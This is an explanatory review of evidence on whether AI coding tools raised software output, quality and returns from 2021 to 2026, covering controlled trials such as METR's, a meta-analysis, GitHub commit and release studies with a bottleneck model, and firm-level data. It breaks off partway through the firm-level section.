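# AI productivity gains in software output and quality, 2021 to 2026

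## The claim that software output has not risen, and what would test it

AI coding tools write, change or explain code at a user's request, and nearly all of them run on large language models. Programmers adopted them early, and experiments on specific tasks mostly find productivity gains. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) puts the usual gain from AI on individual tasks at 15 to 50 per cent. Some programmers report producing up to ten times their old output.

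The plateau claim is that software output, quality, ambition and returns have not visibly risen from 2021 to 2026 despite AI tools. It rests mostly on the absence of products that somebody should be able to point to if the gains were as large as people report.

### The argument from missing software

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, argued in March 2025 that the gains of five or ten times that developers were reporting could not be field-wide, because AI coding tools had been on the market for about two years and the field's total output had not risen to match. If only a small group of skilled users had gained that much, they should have built something remarkable, but a search for their projects, partly with an AI research tool, found little beyond a reworking of old COBOL business code. Ruthenis guessed at an overall boost of 10 to 30 per cent, plus savings on starting in unfamiliar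 territory. Ruthenis also offered the bleaker theory that the tools hardly help on net, as a half-believed provocation for others to refute.

People might not notice a fivefold gain even if it lasted a year. It would fit five years of progress into one, and most people did not find the software of 2022 transformed from that of 2017. This is a good objection to judging output by impressions, but it has less force against counts of output, which Mike Judge, a software developer, supplied six months later.

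Judge (2025), in *Where's the Shovelware?*, asked why there were not far more new programs. Shovelware is cheap software produced in bulk. His argument does not depend on quality, because even if AI helped people write only bad programs, there should be many more of them. Judge charted new software releases, using graphs from Statista for the app stores. Statista is a commercial provider that keeps its underlying figures behind a paywall. He found the lines "flat at best", with no visible change when AI arrived, and concluded that "nobody is shipping more than before".

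In the same post, Judge describes testing AI's effect on his own work. He had been an early enthusiast until he read a 2025 trial in which developers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. Before each task, he estimated how long it would take by hand and flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI, then compared the actual time with his estimate. After six weeks, AI appeared to slow him down by a median of 21 per cent, but the result was not statistically significant. He reckoned he would need four more months of data to tell whether AI slowed him down or sped him up. He did conclude that AI had not doubled his speed, because six weeks would have been enough to detect an effect that large.

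The most damaging reply to Judge is that much of his data stopped around March or April 2025. Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, argued that the tools had only just become useful by then, and that only early adopters were using them even in September. He mentioned a team with an unlimited AI budget on which no developer had touched the account all August. He also described a program of his own that took about three hours of his attention. It would have taken weeks by hand, and he would never have bothered. That shows a real task-level gain, a change in speed or quantity on one kind of work, but it does not show whether total output rose, which was Judge's subject. Five months later Santo (2026), who had found Judge's question compelling, reported in *The shovelware cometh* that monthly "Show HN" posts, in which users of the forum Hacker News present things they have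 made, had more than doubled in a year.

### The tools from 2021 to 2026

Judge's cut-off matters because the tools of 2021 and 2026 have little in common. GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, previewed its Copilot assistant in 2021 and began selling it in June 2022. Copilot was then an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines as the developer typed. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and many programmers began copying code between the chat window and their own files. In September 2023, Copilot and its rival Cursor brought chat into the editor.

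An agent takes a description of a task, reads through the project, edits several files, runs the result, reads the error messages and tries again. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) dates the first agents to 2024, starting with Devin in March. It dates the two that later dominated to 2025, with Anthropic's Claude Code in February and OpenAI's Codex in April and May. Demirer and colleagues separate interactive agents, which work alongside a developer, from autonomous agents, which work alone until they submit a result. Claude Code and Codex can work either way. GitHub introduced an autonomous agent on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns it a problem as they would to a colleague, and later gets a set of changes to review.

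For many practitioners the real change came at the end of 2025. Simon Willison, a programmer who keeps a widely read blog, dates it to that November, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) judged that with those models coding agents went from making frequent mistakes to being "reliable enough to use on a day-to-day basis". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). These are the impressions of enthusiasts, but GitHub's records moved in the same direction. In February 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits (saved bundles of changes) at about 4 per cent. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents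 opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents started 17 per cent of the site's pull requests (submissions of code for review) in March 2026 and more than 40 per cent in September.

Stronger models came out in the summer and autumn of 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In late November, Willison (2026) wrote in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that Fable 5.2 could build any software he could imagine and clearly describe, and that he doubted he would ever again type most of his code by hand. A data series that stops in 2024 covers autocomplete and chat, and one that stops in April 2025 adds about two months of Claude Code. Neither covers the tools developers were using by December 2026.

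### From a commit to revenue

Several stages separate faster programming from more software for the public. A developer saves work as a commit, which has a short description and which colleagues can later undo. When a piece of work is ready, its author submits a pull request, and other developers inspect the changes, ask for corrections and eventually merge them into the main code. Each project keeps its code in its own repository. From time to time the team packages the repository's contents into a release, a numbered version that people can install. Demirer and colleagues treat these stages as a production line. Two more stages follow that line. Users have to find the release and keep using it, and somebody has to pay for it.

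Speeding up one stage of software production may do very little to raise final output. Suppose each task at a firm needs a day from an analyst, a day from a programmer and a day from a tester. If the programmer becomes five times as fast, the firm still finishes one task a day, because the analyst and the tester have not sped up and are now bottlenecks. Economists call the share of a gain that carries over from one stage to the next its pass-through. Counts of apps also miss own-account software, such as a program a bank writes for its own staff, because the firm neither releases nor sells it.

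The plateau claim therefore bundles four claims, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | What would count against it | When that evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Volume: there is no more new software than before | Commits, repositories, releases or apps rising above their earlier trend | Almost at once for commits, after weeks or months for releases |
| Use: people do not use more new software | More downloads, ratings or time spent | Months after release, once users have found the program |
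| Quality: software is no better | Fewer faults and outages, safer code, cheaper upkeep | After the code has run for months or years |
| Returns: nobody earns more from it | Higher revenue, profit or measured productivity | With company accounts and national statistics |

Ambition, meaning whether people attempt larger or harder projects, fits mostly under use, because the best evidence for it is what the new programs do and who depends on them.

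The four questions can easily have different answers. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps from mid-2025 in most of the marketplaces they examined, but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months. Quality can also improve while volume stays flat. A developer who learns to build screen mock-ups five times faster may spend the same hours on them and deliver more detailed ones after more rounds of comment. That gain would not show up in a count of releases. Steam engines, dynamos and computers all took a long time to raise measured productivity, so returns could still be flat in 2026 even if volume had begun to climb a year earlier.

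Ruthenis asked mainly about the usefulness of software, and Judge asked only about its volume. A large increase in new programs would therefore answer Judge's question but not Ruthenis's.

### How large a gain would show

Flat counts are strong evidence against some claims and almost none against others, and a little arithmetic separates them. Suppose that one developer in seven, or 14 per cent, became ten times as productive and the rest stayed the same. If those developers had average output to begin with, the new total would be

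0.86 × 1 + 0.14 × 10 = 0.86 + 1.4 = 2.26

times the old one. No chart of releases could hide a rise of 126 per cent, so flat counts refute that claim. More generally, if a share *p* of developers multiply their output by *m*, the total becomes 1 + *p*(*m* − 1) times its old level. With one developer in a hundred at ten times, it comes to 1.09, which would be much harder to see.

The expected rise in output also depends heavily on what developers mean by "AI makes me ten times faster". Writing code is only part of the job. If it takes a third of a developer's working time and AI makes that third ten times as fast, the whole job takes 2/3 + 1/30, or 0.7, of the old time, and the developer gets through 1.43 times as much work. If 14 per cent of developers improve by that much, total output rises by only 6 per cent. If the same developers mean that they finish ten times as much work, total output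 roughly doubles. Judge's charts are strong evidence against a doubling, but they provide very little evidence about the smaller rise.

Direct estimates of AI's effect on output from the period Judge charted are also small. Daniotti et al. (2026), in *Science*, trained a program to recognise AI-written Python code. The human examples were functions mostly from 2018, before capable models existed. To produce the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English and a second wrote a new function from the description. The researchers ran the detector over more than 30 million commits by some 160,000 developers on GitHub and estimated that by the end of 2024 AI was writing about 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States. They then compared each US developer's output across quarters, adjusting for trends common to all of them. Going from no AI code to 29 per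 cent was associated with 3.6 per cent more commits.

Experienced developers accounted for all of that rise; their commits went up by 6.2 per cent. Early-career developers used AI more but showed no measurable gain. The preprint of the same work, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), had estimated the overall effect at 2.4 per cent, using a larger set of commits and with AI writing 30 per cent of functions. Both overall estimates probably understate what the tools could do, because the detector's mistakes dilute them. When Daniotti et al. corrected for those mistakes, the effect grew substantially. Averaging over earlier experiments, they calculated that the same level of AI use should raise productivity by 6.0 to 15.7 per cent. But they acknowledge in the preprint that their design is not the best for establishing cause, and developers may use AI more in busy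 quarters. The data also cover only public Python projects, end before Claude Code existed, and count trivial and important commits equally.

The 3.6 per cent gain that Daniotti et al. estimate is about 1.4 per cent a year when spread over the two and a half years after Copilot went on sale. A gain that small would not be visible in a series of app or game releases that varies by several per cent a year for other reasons, so Judge's flat charts are compatible with the estimate. The gain need not be trivial, however. Daniotti et al. also estimate that US employers spend 637 billion to 1,063 billion dollars a year on coding labour, so 3.6 per cent more code would be worth 23 billion to 38 billion dollars a year if the extra commits are worth as much as the old ones.

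### Three ways to measure a smaller gain

To detect a gain of a few per cent, researchers need a good estimate of what would have happened without AI. Most of the evidence on developers and firms comes from three study designs.

In a randomised trial, chance decides who uses AI, or on which tasks. This balances skill, enthusiasm and the difficulty of the work on average, so the two groups should differ only in the use of AI, and the gap between their results measures its effect. Judge's coin-flipping was a trial with a single participant. Trials give the strongest evidence about cause, but they tend to be small and short, and they cover only the people and tasks that enter them. METR, which had run the trial that unsettled Judge, reported in February 2026 that this kind of selection was causing problems in its later experiment. It was considering remedies that included shorter, more intense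 trials, possibly at higher pay.

A matched event study estimates a tool's effect without random assignment. Researchers align developers by the week each first used the tool, follow their output before and after, and compare each adopter with a similar person who did not adopt. Demirer and colleagues chose comparison developers from the same calendar week one year earlier, with similar records over the previous twelve weeks, because by 2025 many developers who appeared not to use AI were using it privately. People often adopt a new tool as they start a big project, so a burst of work from the project can be mistaken for an effect of the tool. To address this, Demirer and colleagues also required the comparison developers to be active on the matching date, and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI to see whether a false effect appeared.

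Difference-in-differences compares changes between groups. If firms that bought an AI tool went from 100 finished tasks a month to 125 while other firms went from 100 to 110, the tool's estimated effect is 15 tasks a month, the difference between the two increases. In the staggered version, firms adopt at different dates, and those that have not yet adopted serve as the comparison for those that have. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, applied it to 718 firms, with records from January 2021 to March 2026. The method assumes that without AI, output at early adopters and other firms would have followed parallel trends. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by noting that security checks, legal approval and pilot schemes take some firms much longer than others, plausibly for reasons unrelated to how fast the firm is growing. If faster-growing firms instead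 tend to buy first, the estimated effect of AI will include growth that would have happened without it.

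## Controlled trials of developers with and without AI

The early trials tested autocomplete and found large gains. In a much-cited laboratory study from 2023, Peng et al. asked programmers to write a basic web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub Copilot finished 56 per cent faster. The task was easy for AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that most software work is very different, and that language models' training data probably includes many similar servers.

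Microsoft, Accenture and an anonymous Fortune 100 company each gave an AI autocomplete tool to a random subset of their developers for ordinary work. Cui et al., in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, pooled the three experiments, which covered 4,867 developers, and found that the tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the data are consistent with any gain from about 6 to 46 per cent, and the results differed from company to company. Less experienced developers gained more.

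A count of completed tasks can also overstate output, because a developer may split one piece of work into several. Becker and colleagues raise this problem with field studies that reported gains of 14 to 51 per cent in lines of code, commits or pull requests. Their own trial at METR avoided it by fixing the list of tasks in advance and timing each one.

### METR's trial of early 2025

METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them 150 dollars an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes or new features, from a project they already contributed to, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to assign each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the Cursor editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens,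 submitted a pull request for each task, and logged their hours, including time spent on corrections from reviewers.

The developers finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The raw averages differ by 34 per cent, but random assignment put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to correct for that.

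Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

The conditions were hard for an AI tool, because the repositories averaged more than a million lines of code and the developers had, on average, worked on them for five years and made 1,500 commits. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output, the unwritten knowledge that each project depends on, and over-optimism about AI, which may have led people to use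 it where it did not help. They found evidence against some other explanations, since developers rarely broke the no-AI rule and most used the leading models of the time. Inexperience with Cursor is harder to rule out because only 44 per cent had used it before, though those who had were slowed about as much as the rest. With 16 developers, the trial was too small to test each cause properly.

Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, so it is compatible with Cui et al.'s finding that less experienced developers gained the most.

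Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, looked at the ten developers in the same trial who had completed tasks both with and without access to AI. Their pull requests contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines when they could use it, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. Since tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, that estimate implies that lines of code per hour rose by about half. Measuring productivity by lines of code would therefore have shown a large gain, even though the tools made developers slower.

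### Felt speed and measured speed

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20 per cent. AI had actually increased their time by 19 per cent. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting an average cut of 39 per cent and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38 per cent.

The developers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell long tasks from short ones and misjudged only the effect of AI. The measured times came from the developers' own logs, so the discrepancy is between the times they recorded for each task and their impression at the end.

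Effort may explain part of it. Some developers said that working with AI was less tiring, and less tiring work can easily seem faster. A survey of 2,898 engineers in *Beyond the Commit* (2026) is consistent with this. About 86 per cent were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, yet around 60 per cent reported that it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and time saved was only 0.34, and both were self-reported.

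Personal testimony is therefore weak evidence for a fivefold or tenfold gain, though a gap in one trial of 16 people does not prove every enthusiast wrong. People may also be thinking of value when asked about speed, and METR (2026) covered the two separately in a survey published in May.

### METR's second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories, some smaller and newer than those in the earlier trial. A coin flip again decided whether developers could use AI on each task. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and warned that the data were unreliable.

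| Developers | Data from | Change in time per task with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that AI had gone from slowing the original developers down to speeding them up, though both later confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger because of which developers took part and which tasks they brought.

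Recruitment is the first problem. Participants must agree to work without AI on about half of their tasks, chosen at random, and by late 2025 more developers were refusing. Those who expect the most from AI have the strongest reason to refuse, so the sample lacks them. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away.

Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers who joined the trial told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

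Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves 5 per cent of the time on seven of them and 80 per cent on the other three. AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 72.5, a saving of 27.5 per cent. If the developer keeps those three out of a trial, the trial finds a saving of 5 per cent.

More tasks dropped out after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If developers gave up on the slowest tasks, the remaining no-AI tasks would look quicker than they should, and AI would again look less useful.

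Agents made time harder to measure. A developer can work on one task while an agent runs another. Each task may take two hours from start to finish, but the developer completes both in the same two hours, and a log of hours per task does not easily capture this overlap.

Most of these problems make the measured gains too small, so METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound. The bound is not strict, because some developers said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote, and that could bias the comparison in either direction. METR also notes that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the error.

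In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate the missing gains. TFD estimated a speedup of 6 per cent across the whole published dataset, 12 per cent on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25 per cent for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these would have resembled the top of the observed range, which gave a speedup of about 20 per cent. These assumptions favour large gains, but the result is still far below the saving of 18 hours in 20 that the developer above described. The trial could not measure how common such tasks were. The data make a speedup by late 2025 likely, but they cannot distinguish a gain of 10 per cent from one of 50 per cent.

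### The range across studies

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) combined 14 productivity studies from 2022 to 2025 in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*. Because some studies measured time and others commits or lines of code, they converted every result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between the averages with and without AI divided by the typical spread between individuals. The pooled value was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58, where zero means no effect. If output follows a bell curve, the average developer with AI would do better than about 63 per cent of developers without it.

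The average effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in studies inside companies and 0.01 in studies of open-source projects. Neither of the last two differs reliably from zero, but with only three company studies and four open-source ones, that could mean either small gains or imprecise measurement. Studies with a lower risk of bias also showed smaller effects, 0.08 compared with 0.50, although this difference could be due to chance.

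Maier and colleagues estimate the variance of the true effect between settings at 0.22, or a standard deviation of about 0.47. If the effects follow a bell curve centered on 0.33, AI would slow people down in roughly a quarter of settings. METR's early trial would then be an unremarkable result from the lower end of that curve.

Maier and colleagues also added the studies one at a time in order of publication and found that the pooled gain did not grow, although the models had improved greatly. They suggest that model capability may not drive the gains. The evidence for this is weak, because a running average that includes all the earlier studies changes slowly, and a study may be published long after its experiment. The tools had also changed less than the models. Copilot was the main assistant in six of the 14 studies and Cursor in two.

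### Trials of the agents of 2026

Few trials have tested AI agents. Developers in METR's trial could use Cursor's agent in early 2025, but agents that spring were much less capable than those of late 2026. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (May 2026) therefore slightly overstated the gap when it described every study in the literature it reviewed as a test of completion or chat.

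METR has since tried a design in which every participant uses AI, so nobody has a reason to refuse. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, participants had eight hours of active time to make a model-training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because nobody worked without AI, the pilot does not measure the total gain from AI, and it covers only one task. Still, if moving from one Anthropic model to a later one can nearly halve the time, averages from 2022 to 2025 are a poor guide to how much AI helps developers in December 2026.

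*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) preregisters an experiment that should help with the missing comparison. The experiment tests whether access to AI raises developers' performance and whether the benefit grows with expertise. The same AI models also attempt every task alone, which would show how much the developers add. The registration contains hypotheses but no results.

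### From a timed task to finished software

METR's trials provide causal evidence only about work that developers already meant to do. Trials of this kind miss whatever AI adds by making new projects, such as Searls's small program, worth starting.

The gain is also smaller when averaged over the whole industry. If half of all developers used autocomplete and each completed 26 per cent more tasks, as in the three companies, the total work completed would rise by 13 per cent over the years in which they adopted the tool, provided the extra tasks were as large as the old ones. Demirer and colleagues find that such gains in completed tasks have only partly reached the software that people release and use.

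Longer trials can follow people further. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial in which 400 researchers, chosen at random, received Claude Code. After six months they had started 14 per cent more empirical projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months may be too short to finish a paper, and the participants were social scientists, not software developers. No comparable trial has followed developers from the first line of code to a product with users. The evidence on that process comes from records of ordinary work, which don't require anyone to give up AI and which METR also plans to use.

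## From code written to software released: records of developers and firms

Two teams of economists have used records of ordinary work to follow code beyond the stage where timed trials end. Demirer and colleagues tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, and Chen and Stratton tracked 718 firms. Both found that AI tools increased the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software. They differ on how much the code increased and whether finished software increased at all.

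### Developers on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues needed the date each developer first used each tool to compare autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents with one method. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied confidential subscription and usage records for Copilot. For other companies' tools, the researchers searched public code for traces. Claude Code reads a file of instructions named CLAUDE.md when it starts, so a developer's first commit to such a file gives an approximate starting date. Codex submits its work from branches whose names begin with "codex/", and GitHub's autonomous agent submits its work from a bot account. For autocomplete, the researchers used people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when it offered only autocomplete.

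The study compares each adopter with a matching developer from a year earlier. It divides each person's weekly output by their own average over the eleven weeks before adoption, then measures the gap between the two results. The preferred figures come from weeks 21 to 30 because output jumps in the first weeks, while people try out a new tool.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Docker (no AI) |
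|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +183% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +22% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | +12% |

Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, is included as a comparison. The autonomous column counts only what the agents themselves submitted, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output. People who adopt an autonomous agent also start using interactive agents about five times as much, so Demirer and colleagues assigned the work inside agents' pull requests to the autonomous tool and the rest of the increase to the interactive one. Autonomous agents raised pull requests more than commits because they open pull requests directly.

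Some of the drop after the first row occurs because AI tends to write verbose code, which adds lines but nothing a user would notice. Lines per commit did not fall after adoption, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller commits.

These percentages are averages that count every developer equally. If one developer goes from two commits a week to four and another goes from 50 to 55, the average gain is 55 per cent, but together they make only 13 per cent more commits. The least active developers had the largest percentage gains, so the average overstates the growth in total commits. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217 per cent in the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent in the most active quarter, who had been making more than three-quarters of all commits. Weighting each quarter of developers by its earlier output gives a rise of about 70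 per cent in total commits, well below the average of 109 per cent.

The contrast is starker for releases. After adopting interactive agents, the tenth of developers who had previously released least often increased their releases by 59 per cent, while the tenth who had released most often showed no significant change (−0.7 per cent, with a standard error of 2.1).

The release gain also varies by tool:

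| Adopters of | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +199% | +146% | +29% |
| GitHub's autonomous agent (developers' own work) | +83% | +67% | +38% |
| OpenAI Codex (developers' own work) | +94% | +62% | 0% |
| GitHub's interactive agent | +43% | +21% | +1% |

The pooled 20 per cent therefore comes from people who took up Claude Code or GitHub's autonomous agent. Codex users changed almost nine times as many lines of code as before but released no more software. This difference may come from the tools or from the people using them, since Claude Code's command-line interface may attract more skilled developers who would get more out of any tool. Demirer and colleagues say that their method cannot separate the two explanations.

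### The headline figures of 180 and 30 per cent

Demirer and colleagues put the cumulative effect of all three generations of tools at 180 per cent for commits and 30 per cent for releases. The first figure is the sum of 36, 109 and 34, and the second is the sum of 10 and 20. The autocomplete figures describe people who subscribed in 2022, and the agent figures describe people who adopted in 2025. The study did not follow anyone from using no AI to using all three tools. A reader of MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) could easily think that the researchers had observed one group of AI users releasing 30 per cent more than a group of non-users.

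The effects may multiply rather than add. Many of the 2025 adopters had presumably been using autocomplete for years, so their earlier output already included its benefit. Commits would then reach 3.3 times their original level, compared with 2.8 times if the effects are added. But if the autocomplete estimate is too high, so is the total. The release figure also includes no effect from autonomous agents, because they cannot publish releases themselves and the researchers could not isolate their contribution.

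### How much of the release gain comes from AI

Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI, GitHub Pro and Docker, to see how much a busy spell at the time of adoption could inflate their estimates. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid service, showed a sharp burst of activity that soon faded. By weeks 21 to 30 their commits were up 14 per cent with a standard error of 11, which is compatible with no effect. The researchers dated Docker adoption by a developer's first Docker configuration file, just as they used the CLAUDE.md file for Claude Code, so any error from this dating method should affect both.

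Docker users made 23 per cent more commits in the long run. Docker itself may have caused some of that increase, so Demirer and colleagues treat 23 per cent as the most that a busy period could contribute. Subtracting it from 109 per cent still leaves an 86 per cent gain in commits, and they reasonably conclude that agents have a real effect on coding activity.

The same subtraction leaves much less of the gain in releases. Docker users' releases rose by 12 per cent, against 10 per cent for autocomplete users, so the autocomplete gain is no larger than the gain among users of a tool without AI. For interactive agents, the subtraction leaves 8 of the 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5, which is not reliably different from zero. But Docker is a tool for shipping software, so it probably did cause some of the 12 per cent rise. On this evidence, interactive agents raised releases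 by between 8 and 20 per cent, with a margin of error at each end.

The way the researchers count releases adds more uncertainty. For each developer and week, they take the repositories the developer worked on in the previous twelve weeks and count how many published a release that week, whether by that developer or a colleague. A developer who uses AI to make small contributions to more projects will score higher even if none of those projects releases more often. Adopters of interactive agents did work on 26 per cent more repositories. The measure also misses some gains, because a second release from the same repository in one week adds nothing and a release with twice as many new features counts the same as any other.

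The release estimates leave out many people who might have gained the most. They cover only developers whose projects had published something in the eleven weeks before adoption, because a percentage change can't be calculated from zero. Of 17,346 Claude Code adopters, 2,800 qualified. The Claude Code sample also excludes anyone whose GitHub activity began after 2019. It therefore misses the kind of person in enthusiasts' stories, such as a designer who published a first program in 2025 with an agent's help. Counts of new software can include such people's work.

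Demirer and colleagues could also see only public code. They checked their method against GitHub's internal records for November 2025 and found that it identified 24 per cent of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent. The other 76 per cent used the agent only in private repositories. Public activity covered 73 per cent of the identified users' use of the agent, so the data on each of them are fairly complete. However, the data cover only open-source work, and most commercial software is private.

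Commits jumped on adoption, while releases rose gradually over the 30 weeks. Quartz (2026) notes that code written today may ship weeks or months later, so some of the gap between commits and releases could be a delay. The tools also changed during the study. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain in commits held steady through the middle of 2025 and rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out that November. Demirer and colleagues attribute the rise to the better model, because autocomplete users, whose model did not change, showed no such pattern. Their developer records end in March 2026 and cover nobody who adopted after December 2025.

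### A model of the bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which software passes through six stages, from lines of code to releases. Each stage after the first combines the work from the previous stage with new effort, such as checking, coordinating and deciding. The model's central quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. Much more code can largely replace careful review if σ is above one, but extra code is of little use without extra review if σ is below one.

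Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A*, and people put the same effort into the next stage as before. The next stage's output then grows by a factor of

[θ *A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the weight on the arriving work: for small changes, 1 per cent more of it raises the stage's output by θ per cent. The researchers chose the values of θ and σ that best reproduced the autocomplete column, because autocomplete helps only with writing code and its gain has to pass through every later stage. They arrived at θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. That makes ρ equal to −3, and the formula becomes

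[0.75 *A*⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3).

Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228 per cent, so *A* starts at 3.28. *A*⁻³ is 0.028, three-quarters of that is 0.021, and adding 0.25 gives 0.271. Raising 0.271 to the power −1/3 gives 1.54, a gain of 54 per cent in files. Using 1.54 as the new *A* gives 1.30 for commits, and the later stages are calculated the same way. The table shows the results beside the measured gains, along with the formula's results if code were unlimited.

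| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Unlimited code, model | Interactive agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +51% | +54% | +59% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +32% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +20% | +65% |
| Repositories | +14% | +13% | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +9% | +20% |

As *A* grows without limit, *A*⁻³ approaches zero and the stage's gain approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. Four more stages reduce that to 1.09. Going from about three times as much code to an infinite amount would therefore add less than half a percentage point to the gain in releases. If the formula is right, a developer who can write ten times as much code but is no faster at anything else can expect to ship less than 10 per cent more software.

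The gains from interactive agents exceed this ceiling at every stage, so these agents must do more than speed up the writing of code. They can also edit across many files, summarise changes and prepare material for a reviewer, while autonomous agents write the commits and open the pull requests. A gain at a later stage passes through fewer bottlenecks. When the interactive agents' 65 per cent gain in pull requests is put into the formula for the last two stages, it gives gains of 34 per cent for repositories and 21 per cent for releases, against measured gains of 26 and 20 per cent. On these numbers, a 65 per cent gain in pull requests would raise releases more than twice as much as unlimited code would.

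In Demirer and colleagues' model, human checking limits how much of an agent's work counts. Suppose an agent produces 20 changes a day and a developer has two hours to review them, at six an hour. Twelve changes count and the other eight go unused. If a newer AI model writes code that takes half as long to check, all 20 count, even though the agent is no faster. This is why the researchers expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as the tools improve.

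The model uses the same two values at every stage and holds human effort fixed, although a developer who saves time on writing code could spend it on reviewing. Demirer and colleagues call the production function highly stylised and the exercise suggestive.

A bigger problem is that the formula also fits Docker tolerably well. Docker users changed 183 per cent more lines, and from that starting point the formula gives gains of 52, 29, 19, 13 and 9 per cent at the later stages. The measured gains were 68, 23, 22, 4 and 12 per cent. The fit is worse than for autocomplete, but the gains shrink in much the same way. Docker does not write code, so AI-written code piling up in front of human reviewers cannot be the reason its gains shrink. Lines of code vary enormously from week to week and releases hardly vary at all, so any busy spell may increase lines by a much larger percentage than releases.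 The shrinking pattern alone is therefore weak evidence of a human bottleneck. Observing the review stage directly would give better evidence.

### Inside 718 firms

Chen and Stratton use data from Jellyfish, a company whose platform helps managers track the work of engineering teams. The records cover about 700,000 workers and 300 million events, drawn from code repositories, calendars, staff lists and the logs of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. They also include data from Jira, where teams list and assign work. A Jira "issue" is one piece of work, such as a bug to fix, and an "epic" is a whole project or feature. A team resolves an issue once its code is running in the live product, so resolved issues are a better measure of finished software than pull requests.

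Chen and Stratton estimated the effects of assistants and agents separately.

| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
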